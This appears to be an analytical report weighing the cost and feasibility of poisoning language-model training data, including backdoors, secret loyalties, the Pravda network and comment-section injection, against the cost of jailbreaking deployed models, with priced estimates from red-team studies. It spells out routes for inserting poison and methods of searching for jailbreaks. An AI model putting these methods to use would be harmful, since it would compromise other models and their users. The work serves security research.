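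Researchers can already plant narrowly triggered behavior in small models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open models to encourage users toward extreme acts, but only when the user already held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. The behavior appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the user's views didn't fit and at most 1% where the politician was somebody else. Auditors who could only question the models and didn't know which politician to ask about failed to find the behavior, but a check of the training data did pick out planted examples.

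Lamerton and Roger controlled the whole fine-tuning process and trained on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger, trained under matched conditions, worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took far longer to plant and worked less often, even though it was narrow. In a discussion of *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, its author argues that the hard part is getting a model to pursue someone's interests as a goal through training data alone. A frontier model already has information about a given government and its aims, but turning that information into a lasting disposition may take much more poisoned data than training the model to output a fixed piece of code.

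So the most valuable behavior is probably also the hardest for an outsider to plant. Insiders could plant it more easily, but they may not need to poison the training data. Forethought suspects that leading companies can't yet reliably stop someone from swapping a deployed model for another version. If so, the simplest method is probably to train or instruct a copy to be loyal and swap it in after the audits. That supports the view that controlling the weights is worth a great deal, but it gives little support to the value of data poisoning.

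### How many people a backdoor reaches

The 1.2 billion figure is a ceiling. The number of people a backdoor actually affects is roughly

users × share whose inputs contain the trigger × attack success rate.

If the trigger is a secret word that only the attacker knows, the middle term is almost zero. Rando and Tramèr's password would be in every copy of the model, but it would have no effect on anyone who didn't use it. It is more like a very good jailbreak that only the attacker can use. To harm other people with a secret string, the attacker needs the same access to their inputs that prompt injection requires.

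Removing the trigger makes the middle term 100%, but then everyone can see the behavior, including the developer's testers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a million affected conversations leads somebody to report the problem, and that the developer then fixes it. On average, the behavior will affect a million conversations before the first report whether the trigger is common or rare, but a rarer trigger makes this take longer. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week, behavior without a trigger reaches a million conversations in about eight minutes. Behavior that affects 1,200 conversations a week takes about 16 years, and the model will have been retired long before then.

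In this simple model, a rare trigger gives the attacker time and a choice of victims, but it doesn't increase the number of people they can hope to affect. An attacker who wants to affect more people would do better to make each instance of the behavior harder to recognize, for example by planting a slight political slant instead of an obvious falsehood.

Undisclosed behavior that appears often tends to be discovered. In July 2025 people found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged this and called it an unintended result of the model knowing where it came from. Nobody has shown that the behavior was deliberate, but if an attacker had planted it, it would no longer have been secret.

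A middle course is to pick a trigger that the intended victims will supply themselves. Hu and colleagues compared a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, with file paths containing an AI company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. On the largest model, the attack succeeded 10.5% of the time with the rare string and 92.7% of the time with the paths, including paths that weren't in the poisoned data. An attacker could use this to target one organization without access to its machines. *GREAT* (2025) describes a related idea in RLHF, using backdoors that respond to a class of inputs, including triggers that weren't in the poisoned data.

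An everyday trigger is harder to keep secret, since the developer may set it off by accident during testing. That seems especially likely when the developer is the target. Still, these results weaken the claim that an attacker must choose between a backdoor that affects almost nobody and one that everybody notices.

### The Pravda network

The best-known real attempt to influence chatbots on a large scale, the Pravda network, didn't use a secret trigger. The network, which has no connection with the newspaper, is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a European language model, reports that the network had more than 190 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had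 fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network's intended audience might be machines. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they call the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

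That is not necessarily a success for poisoning, because a chatbot can pick up a false story either from its training data or from a web search it runs while answering. Only the first is a training-time attack. The second is closer to an inference-time attack, because a search result is an input to a finished model. The press coverage mixed the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data."

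Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, all of which could search the web, with 13 prompts based on the network's claims. They ran each prompt four times on each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of those 34 described the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation, though about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports." Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

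The citations came almost entirely from prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids," subjects on which a search finds little except bad sources. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using prompts designed to get around safety filters, and counting answers that mentioned a claim to warn about it.

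Alyukov and colleagues' study was small, and its prompts were all in English. Their explanation also doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who publishes millions of articles may be filling data voids on purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create such voids artificially. Their finding about reach is stronger. To receive one of these falsehoods, a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards also have to fail. The network has no secret trigger, but the obscurity of the subject limits who is affected in much the same way.

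Neither audit can show what the models learned in training, because neither separated training from search. A link to a Pravda site suggests that the model used search. The 17 answers that supported a false claim without citing a Pravda link for it could reflect training or some other website. Testing this properly would require asking the same questions with search turned off, or training two otherwise identical models with and without the network's articles.

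The network also shows that a broad campaign has little protection once somebody notices it. People found the websites before anyone had shown an effect on a model, and developers could then block them. TildeOpen's developers removed the network from their training data along with other sites under EU sanctions. Such a filter can miss copies of the stories on other sites, and it doesn't help models that have already trained on the articles. But it takes very little effort, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the poison would have worked.

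## What a training-time attack costs and how little its author can test

Souly and colleagues found that a poisoner does not need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, at least to plant a simple backdoor. Earlier studies of pretraining generally assumed that one did, which would mean that each generation of models takes more text to poison, since larger models train on more data. If an attack required as much text as the Pravda network published in one year, 3.6 million articles, few attackers could manage it.

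### A fixed number of documents

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. To separate the effect of model size from the effect of data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

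The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers chose this behavior because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens,

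perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it) ],

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. If every token were a blind pick among k equally likely ones, the perplexity would be k. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text had noticeably degraded by then.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

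Anthropic's charts show that the trigger had little effect on the two largest models until they had been trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the effect rose steeply. A poisoner who gets slightly too few documents into the training data therefore achieves almost nothing.

The team then tested a different backdoor, which switches a model's output from English to German, on the public 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia. They resumed its training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the training data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Putting many of them in the same batch (the group of examples processed before each adjustment of the model's weights) made the attack less efficient, perhaps because learning the behavior takes a certain number of separate adjustments.

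Post-training showed the same pattern with a harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They got similar results from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, where the language-switching backdoor needed somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at every dataset size. In formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 increases log log n by only about a quarter. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points.

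The backdoors weakened when training continued on clean data. In one Pythia test, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further training steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. The backdoors faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, although all of them worked almost perfectly at first. Souly and colleagues had too few cases to explain why. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. As a stand-in for safety training, the team also trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%.

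### Does the number hold for attacks that matter?

The study doesn't show whether an attacker could use 250 documents to plant something useful in a leading model. Its pretraining backdoors only made models produce gibberish or German, and its safety training was only simulated. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, about one fortieth of the 11 trillion that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a model with 520 billion parameters. Anthropic also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training than to cause gibberish.

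Newer results suggest that it takes more poisoned documents to make a finished product carry out a harmful action. Hu and colleagues planted a malicious command in command-line agents. They also tried smaller amounts of poison on their largest model, using the less effective of their two triggers. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as much poison, it did so on 20.0%.

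The 2,500 documents were ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, but they were short. Together they held about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in the other study. So a similar volume of poison reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' study but only rarely produced a malicious command in Hu and colleagues'. However, the 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did worse, at 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to random variation. They didn't test small amounts of poison with their more effective trigger, which might have done much better.

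Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.001% of the training tokens were poison, the smallest pretrained model favored the attacker's company 3.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did, and the largest did so 11.2 points more often. The largest model's training set was 20 times as large, so it also contained 20 times as much poison. The result therefore fits the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share. Hu and colleagues' results are better evidence that model size itself matters, since all their models trained on the same number of tokens.

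An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything probably faces a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with various shares of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. They found that

relative increase ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. In their experiments a was not a whole number, which is surprising. In a simple smooth model of training, a small share of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model already sits at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is nearly flat, so a small move costs only about ε². The researchers show that data with many rare but informative examples can produce other exponents. Their study had no backdoor and used much larger shares of poison,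 so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 250-document result. It does suggest that general sabotage takes a share of the data, which gets more expensive as datasets grow.

### Writing poison and getting it in

Poisoned documents are cheap to write. A program can produce gibberish for almost nothing. Hu and colleagues used a commercial language model to write their documents, which totaled about 100 million tokens at the highest dose. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost $1,500, and the smallest dose they tried would cost less than $10.

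Getting the poison into a dataset has sometimes been cheap too. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. Such datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains have expired, so an attacker can buy them and serve different pictures to everyone who downloads later. In a talk on this work, *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, Carlini said he could have poisoned the data of anyone who had used LAION-400M in the previous six months. The researchers proposed publishing a fingerprint of each picture so that developers could detect a swap. They also showed that someone could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, and proposed making the timing less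 predictable. Neither method reaches most of the text that language models are now trained on. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, and 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl stores the text itself, so buying an expired domain doesn't change the copies already in the archive. This supports Anthropic's view that access was always the attacker's main difficulty.

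Graf and colleagues measured a route that is open to almost anyone, the comment sections under web pages. They broke the chance of success into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters).

Of 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, 3.4% had comment sections. The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of these pages rather than posting on real websites, and 71.9% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text. Of the remaining pages, 5.5% passed Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of crawled pages that would have a comment section, keep the replaced comment and pass the filters, which is about 0.13%.

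At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which allows for a lower chance of inclusion, and consider this feasible with automation. Most attempts fail because the page has no comment section, which an attacker can check in advance. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need roughly 6,300 comments.

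That figure is probably too optimistic for the attacker, because real sites use spam filters and moderators, whose effect can't be measured from stored copies. The comments in the study averaged 37.5 words, whereas Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, making them more than 30 times as long. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their typical length, so their results don't show whether 250 short comments would have any effect. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against treating separate demonstrations of each step as evidence for a complete attack. Here, one team measured inclusion in the training data and another measured the effect of 250 documents already in it.

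Graf and colleagues also examined automated web advertising, which places an outsider's text on many sites at once. The ads' text doesn't appear in the plain text that the crawlers produce, so an attacker could pay for a large campaign and contribute nothing to the training data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, which affects some kinds of poison more than others. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison, the type in the 250-document result, but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to shift a model's opinions.

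### All or nothing

The average chance that a document is included in training data can mislead an attacker, because documents from the same source tend to be included or excluded together. Developers block whole websites, as TildeOpen's did with the Pravda network. Dolma 3's filters keep or discard an entire page, including any comments on it.

Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents in the dataset and publishes 500, each with a 30% chance of inclusion. If the outcomes are independent, about 150 will get in and the attack will fail. Publishing 1,000 would fix this, since about 300 would get in and the chance of at least 250 is above 99.9%. But if all the documents are on one website, which the developer either keeps or blocks as a whole, the chance of success is 30% however many more the attacker publishes.

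Spreading poisoned documents over many sites helps, but they may still share a weakness. Developers remove near-duplicates, so 250 copies of one text could shrink to one. Removing duplicates made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, presumably because each comment sat on a different page. A filter that scores one style of writing low will also tend to reject everything in that style, wherever it appears. Varying the documents reduces these risks but takes more work, and the attacker can't be sure which similarities the developer's filters will catch.

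### What the poisoner can't see

Even when poisoned data gets into the training set, the attacker can't see how the model is trained on it. Developers of closed models generally don't publish their exact data mix, filters or training settings, and they may not have settled some of these when the attacker has to act. These choices can greatly change the attack's outcome.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo depended strongly on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Reaching 80% success took 20 examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. They also found that poison at the very end of Llama's fine-tuning had little effect if the learning rate fell during training, as it commonly does. Hu and colleagues add that many developers now finish pretraining with a phase of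 higher-quality data, and that nobody knows how well poison survives it.

Wording mattered even more. Hu and colleagues wrote the same association between trigger and command in two styles. On their largest model, with the more effective trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with one style and 3.2% with the other. They could compare the styles because they trained and tested models with both. An attacker outside the company would have to choose a style before seeing any results.

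Because of the threshold, an attacker who overestimates how many pages will get through the filters may achieve nothing. Suppose an attacker relies on the 0.13% estimate and plants 190,000 pages, but the target's filters are stricter and the true rate is 0.03%. Only 57 poisoned pages reach the training data, fewer than the 100 that had no effect in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The attacker can protect against this by planting several times more pages than seem necessary, but that gives other people more chances to notice.

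Someone who can see the data can do the opposite and use less poison. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study a malicious rater who can reverse choices between pairs of answers but can't write new ones. In the simplest version, the reward model describes each answer by n numerical features and learns only how much weight to give each. Let Φ be a table of the feature differences between the two answers in each of N pairs, and let z be the list of changes the rater makes to the labels. Any other list z′ has the same effect on the reward model if

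Φz′ = Φz.

When there are many more pairs than features, many lists satisfy this equation, so the rater can look for the one with the fewest changes. Kusaka and colleagues used this method to considerably reduce the number of changes that existing attacks need. But the calculation requires the labeled dataset and the features, and an ordinary rater would see only a small part of the dataset and none of the features.

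Once the model is released, an attacker with access to it can try the trigger, but a weak backdoor is easy to miss. At the lowest dose of poison Hu and colleagues used, an attacker would need to try about 70 prompts, 32 times each, to expect the agent to run the command on one of them. An attacker who gave up earlier would wrongly conclude that the poison had failed. Repeated tests also leave a record of the trigger in the developer's logs.

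### Rehearsing on another model

Without this feedback, attackers rely mainly on surrogate models. Most research on whether poisons transfer from a surrogate to the real target concerns image classifiers. In these attacks, the attacker slightly alters training pictures, much as Fawkes does, so that a model trained on them later mislabels a particular picture.

Transfer often works in these tests. *Witches' Brew* and *MetaPoison*, both from 2020, moved poisons between quite different kinds of network. In *MetaPoison*'s best case, poisons made on one network succeeded more than 70% of the time on others. The researchers also retrained victim models with different settings, and were surprised that the poison still worked when the trainer used data augmentation, a standard technique that randomly modifies the pictures. *Witches' Brew* reports transfer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,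 when only 0.1% of the pictures carried poison.

But *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) found its attacks sensitive to data augmentation. One method that worked consistently on a dataset of small images did much worse on ImageNet. The poisons did transfer between kinds of network, so an attack that still works after a change of model can do worse on different data.

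A surrogate should therefore resemble the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) tested simple classifiers, and its results suggest that a close match between surrogate and target matters most for poisoning. Some poisons made on a surrogate did more damage than poisons made on the target itself. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, adds that matching the target's complexity helps, and that some attackers prepare their poison on several models at once. Attackers who know less about how the target represents its data can still succeed, but less often.

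In these studies of language poisons, the attackers wrote documents instead of calculating tiny changes from a surrogate's weights, so there is less reason to expect a poison to work on only one model. Souly and colleagues took their gibberish attack from a 2024 study that shared two authors with theirs, and it worked on their new models at all four sizes. Hu and colleagues designed their poison without using the finished agent's conversation format, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. Neither team tested whether a poison tuned on one company's training recipe works on another's, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

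A single rehearsal can also mislead an attacker about how often the attack will succeed. The 20.0% success rate that Hu and colleagues report for the full dose of poison comes from one of three runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average over all three was 10.5%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. An attacker who saw only the best run would expect about three times the success rate of the other two.

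Rehearsal can be affordable at a small scale. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter run took about nine hours on four machines. If each machine holds eight chips, as is usual, and a chip rents for an illustrative $3 an hour, that comes to about $860. By a common rule of thumb, the computation needed for training is about

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Souly and colleagues' largest run would then have needed about 50 times as much computation, or $43,000 at the same price, and training the 520-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens would need about 85,000 times as much, or $73 million. These rough figures cover one successful run and exclude post-training and failed attempts.

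This makes the near-constant number of documents more useful to poisoners, because if the same 250 documents work at every model size, an attacker can test them on a cheap model and expect a similar result from an expensive one. Resuming training from a public checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model), as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, is cheaper still. But small models are a less reliable guide to whether an attack will survive post-training in a large one. Backdoors survived better in larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiments, while the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted survived less well in larger models.

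Attackers can also test parts of the process without training anything. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run published filters on a draft to see whether it would pass. This works best against open projects that release their data and tools. For a closed model, earlier releases from the same company offer some clues about its habits. If a previous poison worked, the attacker learns that the source got into the training data and that the behavior survived. If it failed, the attacker doesn't know whether the developer never collected the page, filtered it out or trained the behavior away.

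### The wait for a result

After the attacker publishes the poison, a crawler has to find it, and the developer has to train a model on that crawl and release it. The attacker doesn't control when any of these steps happens. A page that appears just after the developer collects the data can affect only a later model.

The delay reduces the attack's value. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that something spoils it, such as a website closing, a researcher finding the poison or the attacker no longer needing the result. The chance that the attack still works after a year is 0.95¹², or 54%, and after two years it is 29%. In the earlier toy game, an unseen poisoning had to be worth about 1.4 times as much as a jailbreak for the two to do equally well. With a year's wait at this rate, it would have to be worth about 2.6 times as much.

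Waiting is especially bad for an attack aimed at a particular event, such as an election, because the right model may come out too late. It is less of a problem in the design Hu and colleagues tested, because the attacker can replace the malicious program after the model is released.

While the attacker waits, a poisoned page that stays online can enter many datasets, because developers often collect the same parts of the web. DCLM and FineWeb, two other open training datasets, consist entirely of text from Common Crawl. One batch of poison may therefore get several chances, at different companies and in successive models, without further work from the attacker. These chances aren't fully independent, because a document that fails one developer's quality filter may well fail the next one's too.

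## What an inference-time attack costs in 2026

Each attempt to attack a finished model costs cents and gets an answer almost at once. Several organizations that jailbreak models for research have published their total costs, which range from tens of dollars to more than $14,000, depending mostly on the model and what the attacker wants from it.

### A price list

The most systematic prices come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a paper from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All four are closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's servers.

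The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. The goal was to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

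A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. Testing every combination in full would have been too expensive, so the team used three rounds. A combination had to succeed on four of eight requests in an area, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72. Automated graders decided whether each answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful detail. People checked 600 answers and found that the graders had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the counts are more likely too low than too high.

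Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, while the expert's hand-built set produced 385 on Grok and 231 on Gemini. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked in at least one area, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Neither method found universal jailbreaks on Claude or GPT.

FAR.AI's headline prices are $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which is what the team spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of those 63 may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost of finding the first one:

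cost ≈ price per try × candidates tried before a success × tries per candidate.

Their imagined attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four work, and otherwise runs it about 100 times to make sure it is reliable. The results by area were:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
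| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The absolute costs depend heavily on the method. For cyberattacks with Grok, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24, about a ninth of the figure in the table. It also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every area tested. This conflicts with the technical results, in which random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, and the universal jailbreaks it did find tended to work in a single area. But the ranking of the models stayed the same under every method the team tried.

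The quick check saves an inference-time attacker money, and a poisoner has no equivalent. The estimates suggest that skipping it and running every candidate about 100 times would cost roughly five to eleven times as much. For cyberattacks with Gemini, the cost would rise from $581 to $6,200.

These prices cover only the queries, not the attacker's time or any accounts the company closes, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI says they measure how hard an attack is to find, not what it would sell for.

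### Why two models held

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit that depends on the size of the test. If 3 in 1,000 random combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 would all fail would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work. Timm and colleagues converted that limit into dollars, which is why the same figure appears for Claude, for GPT and for biology on the two weaker models. A bigger test that also found nothing would have given a higher figure for the same safeguards.

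The limit also applies only to this kind of search, because the team left out attacks in which a program keeps changing its prompts in response to the target's answers. Running those on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which fits what Nasr and colleagues found. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that reusing public methods no longer works on Claude and GPT, but much weaker evidence that jailbreaking them costs at least $14,200.

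Timm and colleagues credit the difference between the models to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, including filters on prompts and answers, and monitors that check the model's reasoning or internal activity. Anthropic introduced such filters with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI used several layers in ChatGPT Agent that July. The researchers didn't switch off any layers in the experiment, so they can't confirm this explanation, but the results for older models are consistent with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors. Grok 4.5 yielded more of them under random search than Grok 4.3 did, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

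Anthropic's tests of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, also suggest a large effect. *Explained*, Kumari's Business Standard article on jailbreaks, reports that the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker picking prompts at random from that collection would need about 23 tries per success, up from about 1.2.

Anthropic has also relied on red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. Timm and colleagues cite the 2025 paper on the classifiers, whose title includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". At an illustrative $100 an hour, a thorough 2,000-hour search of a defense would cost $200,000, though a single attacker might get lucky much sooner. For Fable 5, Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber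 jailbreaks for review.

Other counts make the same models look weaker. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on the day of its release in June. The count comes from 0DIN, a bug-bounty company, which also found 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. FAR.AI found none on Opus 4.8. The two results are compatible if most of 0DIN's jailbreaks were too narrow or unreliable to pass FAR.AI's 75% test on weapons and cyberattacks. Fable 5's safeguards may also have changed, because Anthropic withdrew the model shortly after its release, following a widely publicized jailbreak, and later restored it.

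### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute measures robustness by how long its own team of specialists takes to find a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of that team, compares two models released six months apart. The team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. By December 2025, when FAR.AI published the talk, the team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

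The time varied almost as much within a single model. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, which Davies attributes to companies concentrating their efforts on a few areas. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. In data from a public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and a capability score accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies concludes that gains in robustness come from targeted investment, which agrees with FAR.AI's explanation of its own results.

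At an illustrative $200 an hour, 10 minutes of an expert's time costs $33 and seven hours cost $1,400. For a well-defended model, skilled labor could cost much more than the queries on Grok or Gemini did. It could also cost much less than $14,200, because an expert learns from each failure and FAR.AI's random search didn't. The comparison is loose, though, because the two figures are for models from different years. Davies later co-wrote a 2026 paper on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack. Timm and colleagues left this attack and others out of their test as too expensive.

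Davies calls time a rough measure, and his team's times are an especially rough guide to how long an ordinary attacker would need, because the team had been doing this work for two years. In a public contest that the testing company Gray Swan ran in November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, although together they sent 5.7 million messages.

### Trying again

Suppose each try costs c and succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Let E be the expected number of tries. The attacker always makes the first try, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so

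E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

The expected cost of one success is therefore c/p. The chance of at least one success within n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

As an invented example, suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of attacks, so each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, and each try costs c = $0.05. The attacker needs 1,000 tries on average, at a cost of $50. An attacker who makes up to 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of success, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tries, or $150.

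Measured values of p are mostly higher than that. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports that 2.8% of the messages in the November contest broke a model. The rate was 0.3% for the hardest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At five cents a message, one break would cost about $17 on Terra and 44 cents on Nemotron. The tracker also puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon.

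But these are single breaks, and a serious project rarely needs only one answer. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, and each takes a separate search with p = 1% and c = $0.05. Each answer then costs $5, for a total of $500. A universal jailbreak that costs $278 to find and then works 75% of the time lowers the total to about $285, nearly all of it for the search. The search is a fixed cost that an attacker can spread over many requests.

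Independence is a strong assumption, and it usually overstates the attacker's chance of success. Suppose half the requests in a collection have a 0.2% chance on each try and the other half never work, so p averages 0.1%. After 3,000 tries, the chance of success on a randomly chosen request is just under 50%, compared with 95% if every request had the same 0.1% chance. Further tries on the mixed collection would hardly help. But a person who learns from failures can raise p as they go. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

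The company can also limit how often anyone tries. If it closes each account after 20 tries, the attacker in the invented example needs about 50 accounts. With an account price of a and m tries per account, the expected cost becomes approximately

(c + a/m)/p.

If each account costs $10, the attack costs $550, of which only $50 is for queries. If the company checked identities strictly enough to raise the price of an account to $200, the attack would cost about $10,000. A developer can therefore make an attack expensive through stricter identity checks, without making the model any harder to fool.

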